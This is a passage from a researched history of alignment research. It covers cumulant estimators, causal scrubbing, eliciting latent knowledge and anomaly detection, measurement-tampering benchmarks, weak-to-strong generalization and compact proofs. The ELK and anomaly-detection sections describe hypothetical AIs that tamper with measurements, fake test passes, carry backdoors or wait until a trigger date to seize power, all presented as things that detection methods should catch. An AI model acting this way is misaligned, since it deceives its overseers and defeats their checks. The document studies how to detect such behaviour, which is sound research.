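The correction κ(X,Y) is the covariance, which is positive if X and Y tend to be high together. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a small logical circuit has two gates that are each on for 3/8 of the possible inputs, and it outputs 1 if exactly one of them is on. If the gates were independent, both would be on for 9/64 of inputs, and the circuit would output 1 for 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 9/64, or 30/64. But the gates share an input, and both are on for 16/64. The covariance is therefore 7/64, and including it gives the true answer, 16/64.

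With three quantities, there is a correction for each pair and another for all three together:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + E[X]κ(Y,Z) + E[Y]κ(X,Z) + E[Z]κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z)

The last term accounts for whatever the pair terms leave out. Suppose exactly one of three equally likely events always happens. Let X, Y and Z be 1 when their event happens and 0 otherwise. The product of their averages is 1/27. No two events ever happen together, so each covariance is 0 − 1/9, and the three pair terms add up to −3/27. Without the last term, the estimated chance that all three events happen is −2/27, which is impossible for a probability. Adding the last term, 2/27, gives the correct value, zero.

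The same pattern holds for four or more quantities. The exact average of their product is a sum over every way of dividing them into groups, and each term in the sum is the product of the groups' cumulants. Presuming independence means setting a cumulant to zero until someone gives a reason not to.

This works well for a handful of quantities, but the number of terms grows quickly. For 1,000 variables there are 500,500 second-order terms, about 167 million third-order terms and about 42 billion fourth-order terms, including those that repeat a variable. Nobody can calculate all of these for a large network, so someone has to decide which ones matter.

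In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues used cumulants to build a simple estimator for circuits. People choose which correlations it tracks, and it carries them forward from one step of the calculation to the next. Christiano and colleagues judged the estimator inadequate, partly because it often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1, as in the example with three events.

### "Is" or "was"

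Greenblatt led Redwood's work on cumulants. His unpublished study of "is" and "was" also added up the effects of single words, pairs and triples. These terms aren't necessarily cumulants, because they break down a model's prediction for one text, while cumulants break down an average over many texts. But both approaches start with separate effects, add corrections for combinations, and become impractical for the same reason.

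Greenblatt chose the task of predicting "is" or "was" because it accounts for a relatively large part of a small model's total error. Almost anything in the text might help with the prediction. He studied models with two to four layers and read an enormous amount of web text to see what affected their predictions. He made the most progress with models designed to use only polynomials, which are easier to break into terms.

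The rules he found were untidy. A model might be more likely to predict "is" after a certain word, and attend more to that word if it was capitalised, while some other effect partly cancelled this out. The neurons then made further adjustments that he couldn't summarise. He could see no way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

Making fifth-order terms practical to calculate took a lot of code. In the podcast with Shlegeris, Greenblatt blamed himself for bad research taste and for spending too long on the software. He still found the cumulant work interesting in some ways, but thought it was ultimately the wrong approach. ARC was also dissatisfied with its own cumulant estimator, partly because it gave impossible answers.

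It's unclear which group first thought of using cumulants in this way. ARC published its appendix in November 2022, and Greenblatt was already working on cumulants by late that year. Shlegeris remembered Redwood "working in parallel with the ARC people" on what it means for an explanation to be accurate, and said that the two groups had collaborated to some extent. Statisticians have used cumulants for more than a century, and they are an obvious tool for correcting an assumption of independence, but since the groups were in contact, one could have suggested the idea to the other.

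### The same test at Stanford

A group at Stanford had already developed a method much like causal scrubbing. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers used an early version of the Stanford method in 2020 to explain how transformers reason about sentences with negation. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and others then developed the theory, known as causal abstraction, from earlier proposals by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. They didn't need ARC's ideas about heuristic arguments, which ARC had yet to publish, or ARC's ties to Redwood.

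In both causal scrubbing and causal abstraction, a researcher draws the explanation as a graph, maps it onto the network and tests it by swapping in activations from other inputs. Redwood's main post didn't list causal abstraction as related work, and a reader soon pointed out the similarity in the comments.

Causal scrubbing and the Stanford method differ mainly in which swaps they make. In the toy example, the network should output "true" for (1, 6, 2), because the second number is above 3. A Stanford researcher could replace B's activation with the one for (8, 0, 4) and check whether the output changes to "false". According to the explanation it should, because the first number is still 1 and the second is now treated as 0, so neither is above 3. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because the two inputs have different answers at B and it only makes swaps that should leave performance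 unchanged.

But causal scrubbing makes some swaps that causal abstraction doesn't, because it can give the same component different inputs on different paths. One commenter at first thought the methods were essentially the same idea with different details. After comparing them more closely, they decided the difference in swaps was bigger than it had seemed, although it might rarely affect which explanations pass.

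Later work brought the two methods closer together. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), first submitted in January 2023, generalised the theory and proposed it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In that version, researchers could make several swaps at once, as Redwood did.

The Stanford work shows that people could arrive at this kind of test without any contact with ARC. If ARC made a difference, it influenced what set Redwood's version apart, such as scrambling everything the explanation doesn't require to stay the same and treating the result as provisional. Even the scrambling might have come from the Mary and John study, in which Wang and colleagues had replaced every head outside their circuit. ARC does deserve credit, but mostly for ideas about how to think about explanations, and Redwood could probably have built a similar test without them.

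### Giving up on explanations

Redwood's researchers applied causal scrubbing to the Mary and John circuit and, in about November 2022, got mediocre scores that changed Redwood's opinion of the whole field. Greenblatt felt that published papers had led Redwood to overestimate how well other researchers understood their models, though he allowed that Redwood might have read the papers carelessly.

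As Redwood's leaders became more pessimistic, several interpretability staff left, partly by their own choice and partly by Shlegeris's. Redwood had about 20 people in mid-2022, including interns and part-time staff. By late 2023 it had four full-time employees and had moved on to AI control.

In a later comment on *Causal scrubbing*, Shlegeris said he still thought the score was the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation covers. But he saw the project's main product as "negative results about interpretability", and was glad that Redwood had stopped because of them. He thought that nobody had faithfully explained a model beyond toy size and that probably nobody could, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed very important to him. He thought interpretability researchers should judge their methods by whether they help with some practical task.

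He also thought the results had hardly influenced anyone else. The method was fairly annoying to implement, and researchers had little reason to try it because it would probably make their own explanations look bad. He blamed the field for not caring enough about whether its explanations were faithful, but admitted that Redwood hadn't convinced many people that a low score was a serious problem.

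Lawrence Chan, the work's first author, replied that this was too negative. He had written his own version of causal scrubbing and used it to check explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and the explanations had held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of public interpretability challenges. Erik Jenner was still pursuing a closely related research programme.

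Chan's examples mostly involved very small networks, so they don't contradict Shlegeris's view that the explanations fail on larger ones. Chan also agreed that so few people used causal scrubbing partly because it tended to give low scores. But in the same discussion, one of ACDC's creators wrote that causal scrubbing had inspired ACDC, a more influential method that finds circuits automatically.

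## Experiments on eliciting latent knowledge and detecting anomalies

ARC wanted to explain networks partly to solve an earlier problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, eleven months before ARC published its work on heuristic arguments. They reasoned about an imaginary vault and left experiments for later. Researchers at Berkeley, Redwood, OpenAI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies and releases open language models, then designed related problems that they could test on real networks.

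### A diamond that only seems safe

The vault holds a diamond and a large collection of devices for stopping robbers. No person can operate them all well, so an AI does it. The AI uses a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out whichever sequence leads to a video they would like.

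Some action sequences produce a video that looks fine even though the diamond is missing. The AI's plan might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. A person who sees only the video will approve. But the predictor has to account for the tampering to predict what the camera will show, so that information must be somewhere in its computation, and ELK is the problem of extracting it.

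More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on them because a clever enough plan could fool every camera, and the owners would always be competing with their own security system.

The Alignment Research Center first considered adding a "reporter" to the predictor. This is a second output that uses the same internal computation to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

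Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. In simple cases that person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and do equally well in training. After a well-hidden theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is still there. If people made mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator would score better because it would repeat them.

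ARC treated its research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. *ELK prize results*, ARC's report on a public contest, gives an example. The human simulator gives the same answer whenever two situations look the same on camera, whereas the direct translator can tell them apart. A builder might therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. The breaker replies that a reporter could earn this reward by making its answers partly random.

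### Unusual reasons

In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described another approach, which Christiano developed with Mark Xu and which does not use a reporter. People start with trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. They then look for an explanation of why the model so reliably predicts that the diamond will appear. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reaching the camera from a stable arrangement of atoms.

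For each new case, a program checks whether the same explanation applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture stays just as steady even though the arrangement of atoms changes. The explanation no longer holds, so the program raises an alarm, without anyone having to list the possible tricks in advance.

Christiano also stated this more generally. Let f(x) be a number the model computes for an input x, such as its confidence that the diamond will appear safe. Suppose f averages 0.6 on the trusted cases and is 0.9 on a new case. The program has to calculate how much of the difference, f(x) − E[f] = 0.3, comes from the usual mechanism. The new case is normal if the usual mechanism accounts for nearly all of the difference and an anomaly if it accounts for very little, regardless of how strange the input looks.

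An explanation could be useful here even if nobody could read it. In most interpretability research, people have to understand an explanation before they can decide whether the model is safe. Here a program only has to check whether the explanation covers a new case, which it could do even if the explanation were millions of steps long. The untidy rules that Greenblatt found for "is" and "was" would be less of an obstacle if a computer could find and check them.

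But ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation. It hoped that heuristic arguments would provide one, and named causal scrubbing, an idea from Redwood, as another candidate. Christiano thought that finding explanations would be even harder than defining them, and that there was a good chance it would be impossible.

Xu discussed a different difficulty in a podcast interview with Filan. Suppose an AI checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and then tries to seize power, but its developers train it only up to day 40. Filan worried that the AI would be using the same mechanism throughout. Xu answered that any explanation of its good behaviour in training must include the fact that the date check always gave the same result, so the explanation fails on day 50, when the check gives a different one.

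Many harmless things also stay constant in training, so this answer would cause false alarms. An AI that has only seen dates before 2024 would set off an alarm on January 1, 2024. Xu thought this was manageable as long as new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones. After a million safe examples, the system could flag everything it had never seen before, and only about one in a million cases would be a false alarm.

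But people also want an AI to respond sensibly when the world changes. Filan imagined an AI in command of an army, part of which suddenly mutinies. The AI would have to think about a problem it had never met. One could say it was still using the same general principles of reasoning, but that description is so broad that it would also cover an AI that had been waiting all along for its chance. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

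### Searching for truth in activations

The first well-known experiment on the subject came from Berkeley, not from ARC or Redwood. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) looked for what a language model represents as true, without using the model's answers or telling it which answers were correct.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". The researchers record the model's activations for both texts. They subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the words themselves no longer give the two groups away. A small classifier, called a probe, then converts the activations into a probability that each statement is true. Training adjusts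 the probe to make this quantity small:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

Here p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for "No". The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises low confidence. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0.25.

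Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ doesn't change the formula's result, so the formula can't determine which side is "true". For their main results, Burns, Ye and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate, though they suggested a way to choose between the labellings without correct answers.

The experiments tested the method with six models on ten sets of questions. One model had already trained on most of these sets. Across the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, a modest improvement on the models' own answers, which were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for any general preference for one answer. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%.

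A second test came closer to ELK. The researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have kept representing the truth while giving worse answers. But the researchers also found that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unusual, not because the model was imitating the mistakes.

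A deeper problem with the method is that properties other than truth fit the formula. If a text includes someone's opinion, "this person would agree" is also true of one statement in each pair and false of the other, so a probe that tracks the opinion can get an equally low loss. The same goes for what a human would believe, so the method can't by itself distinguish ARC's direct translator from its human simulator. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) both took up this kind of criticism. The latter points out that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge.

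Burns, Ye and colleagues cited the ELK report as work on a similar problem, not as the source of their method, which uses a statement and its negation. They said that ARC asked what could work in the worst case, while they wanted to make progress with existing models. They thanked Barnes and Christiano for discussing the work's longer-term impact, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for early suggestions and resources. Collin Burns had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy.

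### Backdoors and fake diamonds

Christiano had suggested that other researchers test anomaly detection on backdoors. A model with a backdoor has been trained to behave normally on ordinary inputs but differently on inputs that contain a hidden trigger. The detector gets a set of clean inputs and has to recognise when a new input has set off the backdoor. The two behaviours have clearly different mechanisms, and researchers can easily check whether a detector works. Christiano had come across the task in two academic papers, one co-written by Jacob Steinhardt.

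Redwood worked on this problem in about early 2023. In the podcast with Shlegeris, Greenblatt recalled that the team began with complicated methods, some based on hopes about causal scrubbing. Simple baselines did better, and the team took too long to find this out. Redwood never published the study, and Greenblatt gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much better the baselines did. He didn't say who suggested the project. ARC is a plausible source given the timing and the connection with causal scrubbing, but the problem was already public.

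Around the same time, Redwood was building a much more direct test of ELK. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where an AI makes several measurements look good without achieving what they are supposed to measure. For example, a programming model might force its tests to pass. Each of the paper's four datasets has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they are sometimes all wrong together. A case is a "fake positive" if every measurement looks good but the real outcome is bad. The detector is not given labels identifying these cases.

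| Data | Question | Measurements | Training examples | Fake positives | Techniques that beat simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the vault? | Shine, hardness, printed contents | 25,000 | 8% | Four |
| Stories | Will the AI in the story really make its profit? | Three checks by an auditor | 3,825 | 13% | Three |
| Text properties | Does a passage meet a certain condition? | Three features of an edited version | 5,313 | 2% | Two |
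| Functions | Is this program correct? | 5 to 10 test cases | 113,560 | 4.5% | None |

The first set turns ARC's vault into short Python programs. A "robber" and a "protector" each run a few lines of code, and then three measurements check for a diamond. In one fake positive, some lines change the vault so that it always reports the right shine and prints the word "Diamond", and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock.

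The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, on the theory that it would need to represent what had really happened. Then they looked for that information in its activations. Their most successful technique overall uses cases where the measurements disagree. If the vault contains something as hard as a diamond but without the shine, someone may have tried to fool the measurements and only partly succeeded. They trained a probe to recognise these cases and hoped that successful tampering would produce similar activations.

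Roger and colleagues scored each technique by the chance that it would rate a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 50%. Probing for disagreement did best on the stories and the text properties, though still much worse than a probe trained on the true outcomes. On the diamond data, they contradict themselves, writing in one place that no technique came close to such a probe and in two others that some nearly matched it.

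The failure on the function data is hard to interpret. The models had trouble even predicting the tests, and this set contains no failed tampering attempts that could leave clues. The researchers also did not train any model to avoid detection, and such training could make the task much harder. Greenblatt later said that weak models had made many things harder and that the simplest methods had again done best.

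Roger and colleagues wrote that ARC's work on ELK and mechanistic anomaly detection had "heavily influenced" theirs, and they credited ARC with the idea of using several measurements to expose tampering. They also said Christiano had helped them create two of their techniques, including the one that looks for disagreement. Steinhardt, who didn't work at ARC, gave them the intuition behind another technique.

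### Models that answer wrongly on cue

EleutherAI approached the same problem differently, by training models to give answers that conflict with their knowledge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), its researchers trained "quirky" models to make systematic mistakes whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The same model answers correctly without "Bob", so the researchers can be fairly confident that it has the knowledge.

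They then tried to read the right answers from the activations of models that were giving wrong ones. The best probe used pairs of opposite statements, like those of Burns, Ye and colleagues, but was trained on correct answers. It closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than any in its training. The second result matters more for ELK, since people could only train a real reporter on questions they can answer themselves. But the researchers had deliberately made the models give wrong answers, and if a model learned to deceive by itself, the truth might be harder to find in its activations.

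EleutherAI also used these models for anomaly detection. For *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), its researchers trained detectors on activations from trusted prompts to flag test prompts that produced very different internal features. They tried many kinds of features and many ways of scoring the differences. Some detectors did very well on particular tasks, but none worked on every task.

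*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* cites Christiano's 2022 post for the general idea of flagging a departure from normal behaviour without knowing its cause. Its detectors, however, have no explanation of the normal behaviour and work more like the factory inspection Xu described to Filan, which rejects any product whose measurements are too far from average. They are much easier to build than what ARC wanted but less informative, because an activation can be unusual for many harmless reasons.

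### Weak supervisors at OpenAI

The experiment that drew the most attention came from OpenAI, which Collin Burns had joined after Berkeley. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how people could supervise an AI more capable than they are. No such AI was available, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the AI.

They first trained the small model on correct answers. It then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and they trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a large model on correct answers. They measured success by how much of the difference the large student made up:

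gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the small supervisor scores 60%, the large model trained on correct answers scores 90%, and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when it learned from the smallest supervisor. When the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even if they contradicted the supervisor's labels, it recovered nearly 80%.

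Other tasks went less well. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, but students closer in size to their supervisors sometimes recovered more than 40%. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This was the most worrying result, because companies train chatbots with models that predict these preferences.

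ARC had warned that a reporter trained on human answers might learn to predict what humans would say. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues cited this warning, used ARC's term "human simulator" and looked for the same failure in their own student models. The students must have copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Long training could make this worse, but larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

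The researchers warned against taking much comfort from this result, which leaves ARC's worst case open. Their large models had little reason to learn how small models behave. But a future AI that has read an enormous amount of human writing may be very good at predicting what humans will believe, so the human simulator could be much easier for it to learn. It might also know things no human has written down, and these could be harder to bring out than the answers to ordinary test questions.

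A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also shows limits, which come mainly from the quality of the weak supervisor and the loss function used in training. It recommends not training the student for too long, in case it learns the supervisor's errors.

### What OpenAI took from ARC and Redwood

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues cited Redwood's benchmark as an example of recent experimental work on ELK, and described their own method as a general way to study problems like ELK. Shlegeris called their OpenAI paper work "along similar lines but using simpler settings, simpler methods", and joked that it had received about a thousand times as much attention as Redwood's. Greenblatt thought this was largely because OpenAI had promoted it more.

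OpenAI is unlikely to have got the idea from Redwood, despite the resemblance and the citation. Redwood published its benchmark in August 2023 and OpenAI published in December, but by Greenblatt's account the OpenAI project took far longer than Redwood's, so it had probably begun before the benchmark came out. The designs also differ. Redwood gave its detectors several measurements and a trusted set, while OpenAI's students had only one imperfect set of labels.

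The link to Christiano is stronger. Burns thanked him, Steinhardt and Dan Hendrycks for "many formative discussions over the years", and the whole team thanked him for technical insights. Hilton of ARC, and Greenblatt and Roger of Redwood, commented on drafts. The team also tested "bootstrapping", in which each model supervises a slightly larger one, and cited two posts by Christiano among its sources for the idea. He wrote them before he founded ARC, so the idea could have reached the team without ARC. The researchers cited an older technique from ordinary machine learning for the confidence reward, their most effective improvement on language tasks.

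ARC therefore deserves some credit for the question and the kind of failure OpenAI looked for, but much less for the experiment's design or its best results.

### A public problem and private advice

By then, people could learn about ELK without knowing anyone at ARC. ARC had put the report online and invited solutions in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, and Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* had explained the problem to the blog's general readers. Christiano and colleagues wrote that many researchers had described similar problems over the previous ten years, and that their own contribution was to discuss the problem more precisely.

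EleutherAI's work is the best evidence that ARC's published work was enough for other researchers to build on. EleutherAI's researchers used ARC's name for the problem, "eliciting latent knowledge", in the title of their paper, and later tested ARC's idea of anomaly detection with methods that didn't come from ARC. They had some ties to the other groups, since they thanked Samuel Marks and Roger and received some of their funding from Open Philanthropy. But all the ideas they took from ARC were ones it had published.

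Redwood had much earlier access. Christiano and colleagues thanked Shlegeris for commenting on the ELK report before it came out. But Redwood's benchmark appeared 20 months after the report, by which time anyone could have started a similar project. Redwood did get practical help from its contact with ARC. ARC had already written about using several sensors to expose tampering, and Christiano helped turn this into training methods, one of which performed best on two of the four datasets. Redwood clearly got this method through direct contact, and another group might have taken much longer to work it out from ARC's posts.

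ARC wanted a detector to check each new case against a formal explanation of the model's normal behaviour. Other groups adopted this part of its plan least. Redwood tried to use causal scrubbing for something similar, but simpler methods worked better, and the published experiments relied on probes, statistical differences or changes to training. ARC kept working on the theory.

Other researchers still use the test cases. *MechELK* (May 2026) tries to recover hidden knowledge from three open models and includes EleutherAI's quirky data among its tests. It reads the models' activations with sparse autoencoders, a tool from the interpretability teams, rather than with ARC's heuristic arguments.

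## Compact proofs of model performance

ARC also paid for an outside project that required far more rigorous explanations than these experiments did. Jason Gross, who had helped verify encryption software during his PhD, wanted to prove that a neural network performs well, using knowledge of how the network works to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues published the results in June 2024 as *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

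### Who had the idea and who paid

Gross and colleagues thanked ARC for funding the project and "making it possible at all", and Christiano for initial support and for advice throughout. In a talk that February, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross described the project as "loosely advised" by Christiano. The paper's list of contributions credits Gross with conceiving the proofs approach. Nobody involved has said that Christiano suggested something similar in conversation, though he may have. Gross also said in the talk that he was drawn to interpretability by Neel Nanda's public write-up of how a small network learns modular arithmetic.

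Lawrence Chan, the first author of Redwood's work on causal scrubbing, led the writing. He turned informal claims into formal theorems and devised a measure of how much of a model each proof leaves unexplained. Three of his causal scrubbing co-authors, including Greenblatt, gave feedback.

Gross and colleagues also followed Redwood's causal scrubbing method in judging an explanation by the model's average performance over a set of inputs. Rajashree Agrawal developed a harsher version for the proofs, which gives the unexplained parts of a network the values that would hurt performance most, rather than activations from other inputs. The team also split attention heads as Anthropic had described in *A Mathematical Framework*.

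There is good evidence that ARC's money and advice made the project possible, but not that its central idea came from ARC. The ideas the team explicitly borrowed for its method came from papers and posts that Redwood and Anthropic had already published.

### What counts as a proof

Each proof consists of a computer program that calculates a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights, and a written argument that this bound is valid for any weights. The written argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

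The simplest program tries every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. At the other extreme, anyone can guarantee an accuracy of at least 0% without looking at the model. An easy compromise is to run a nearly perfect model on half of the inputs, which guarantees about 50%. Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether understanding the model's mechanism would allow a better guarantee for the same amount of work.

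In Filan's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross said that he originally wanted the proofs for their own sake. They turned out to be very hard to find, and he came to see them mainly as a way to grade explanations. Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to the explanation that the whole network matters. A proof based on that explanation would have to run the whole network on every input, so its length would show that the explanation explains nothing.

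### The largest of four numbers

The team trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K was 4 and the vocabulary was the whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no neurons. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 (64⁴) possible sequences.

The models all worked in much the same way. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. If the sequence contains one 62 and three 61s, the 62 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention. If the other three numbers are 40 or below, the 62 gets practically all the attention.

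A proof can use this without checking every sequence. Suppose the input is 40, 62, 50, 10. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so if the model gets the right answer with 40s in both the first and third places, and with 50s in both, it will also be right with one of each. The program therefore needs to check only each combination of the largest number, the last number, one other number and how often that other number appears, assuming the least favourable order. This leaves at most 64 × 64 × 64 × 4, or 1,048,576, cases. The saving in arithmetic is much greater because the program can calculate many intermediate results once and reuse them.

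An even shorter proof considers only two of the three numbers at a time. It puts all the numbers well below the largest into one group and assumes the worst case for them. If the program can't show that the model is right for the whole group, it counts every sequence in the group as a failure.

The table gives the approximate number of operations and the average guarantee for K = 4 and K = 20, both with a vocabulary of 64.

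| Proof | Operations, K = 4 | Guaranteed accuracy, K = 4 | Operations, K = 20 | Guaranteed accuracy, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 4 × 10⁴⁴ | 99.5% (estimate from samples) |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 540 million | 88.4% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% | 17 million | 56.1% |
| Two at a time, with a cheaper check of the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% | 17 million | 32.2% |

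For K = 4, checking every sequence takes about a minute, but each extra number multiplies the number of sequences by 64. For K = 20, checking them all would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof that handles three numbers at a time still took less than two minutes. The check in the last row saves almost no computation in models this small, but the computation it needs grows more slowly as models get larger.

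### Shorter proofs and better explanations

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on the 151 models and tested their approach on another 604 models with longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. Shorter proofs relied on more knowledge of the mechanism and generally gave weaker guarantees.

Chan measures how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the values the program still has to look up. Checking every sequence means looking up 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about 1.1 billion values. The proof that considers three numbers at a time leaves about 16,000 values to look up, and the shorter proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000.

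Knowing the mechanism can also improve a guarantee without lengthening the proof. Suppose a model's score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the last number in the sequence. One part ranges from −10 to 10, and the other nearly cancels it, so the sum is always close to 0. A program that finds the worst case for each part separately will get −20, because it uses a different last number for each part. If the researchers know that the second part depends mostly on the last number, they can add its average for each last number to the first part before looking for the worst case. In the proof that considers two numbers at a time, this kind of correction raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

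More accurate explanations also tended to give better guarantees. Some of the shorter proofs assume that a number's size alone determines how much attention it gets. Among the 151 models, those that fit this assumption more closely tended to have higher guarantees. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in guarantees.

Among all the proofs together, however, those that use more understanding give worse guarantees, because they are also the shortest, and shortening a proof usually loses more accuracy than the extra understanding recovers. Gross and colleagues recognised this as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

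The evidence is narrower than the number of strategies suggests. Of the 102 strategies, 100 are variants of a single design, and all 102 deal with one simple task that the researchers already understood. The team acknowledged that the proofs hadn't led to any qualitatively new insight into the models.

### Small errors that might add up

The main obstacle was what the team called "structureless noise". A model's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices together. After removing the strongest patterns from each matrix, the researchers were left with small numbers that looked random, and they had to prove that these didn't matter.

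In the main model, the leftovers change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Going from one number to the next changes the score by about 7, so the leftovers are almost harmless. But finding the 1.85 limit requires multiplying all four matrices. The best limit the program can guarantee is 5.7 if it multiplies only some of them, and 97 if it multiplies none. An error of 97 could give a number 13 below the right answer the higher score. Across the 151 models, going from partial multiplication to none reduced the average guarantee from 67.5% to 31.6%.

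Filan asked why the researchers couldn't just multiply the matrices, which takes much less computation than running a model on every input. Gross agreed that this would be fine for a model like theirs. But most networks have non-linear steps between the matrices, such as neurons that change negative numbers to zero. A proof then has to cover all the ways these steps might interact, which can take as much work as trying every input.

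Gross compared the difficulty to explaining how a person grows. A complete proof would have to describe the processes that cause growth and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, even one that kills in tiny doses. He thought interpretability researchers spend very little time on the second kind of task.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

A heuristic argument would presume that the leftover errors are independent. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each either 1 or −1. A proof has to allow for a total of 100, because all the errors might have the same sign. If they are independent, the total will typically be around 10.

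ARC published *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* alongside the paper. ARC called provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" and thought the paper demonstrated the problem well, because the guarantees weakened steadily as the proofs got shorter. It still considered the work a useful starting point for alternatives. Gabriel Wu, who was visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same model. It roughly followed the proof that considers three numbers at a time but estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst. According to ARC, the resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees were.

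ARC therefore treated the result as support for its approach. But it had already chosen heuristic arguments by 2022, so the result can't be why it chose them. The experiment is good evidence that worst-case guarantees get loose quickly, even in a tiny model, but much weaker evidence that ARC's estimates would be reliable in a large one, where unnoticed connections are harder to rule out.

ARC also proposed surprise accounting, a counterpart to the trade-off between a proof's length and the strength of its guarantee. It adds up how surprising an explanation is and how surprising the model's behaviour remains once the explanation is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads.

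ARC's example is a logical circuit that outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, for 256 bits in total. A partial explanation is that the last gate outputs "true" if either of its inputs is true, which happens three quarters of the time with random inputs. This takes 1 bit to specify and reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. A full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other half, so one of them is always true. Specifying the matching gates takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. This explanation is also a proof, but ARC's method can give credit to explanations that aren't proofs.

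Gross was more open to combining the approaches. He suggested proving what one can about the structured parts of a network and using heuristic arguments or random samples for the rest, although he said this was "not at all the take of ARC theory". In an October 2024 talk, *Compact Proofs*, his team listed heuristic arguments, sampling and further training of the model as possible ways to handle the noise. An idea from ARC appears most clearly in the project here, but as a suggestion for future work.

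### Later work

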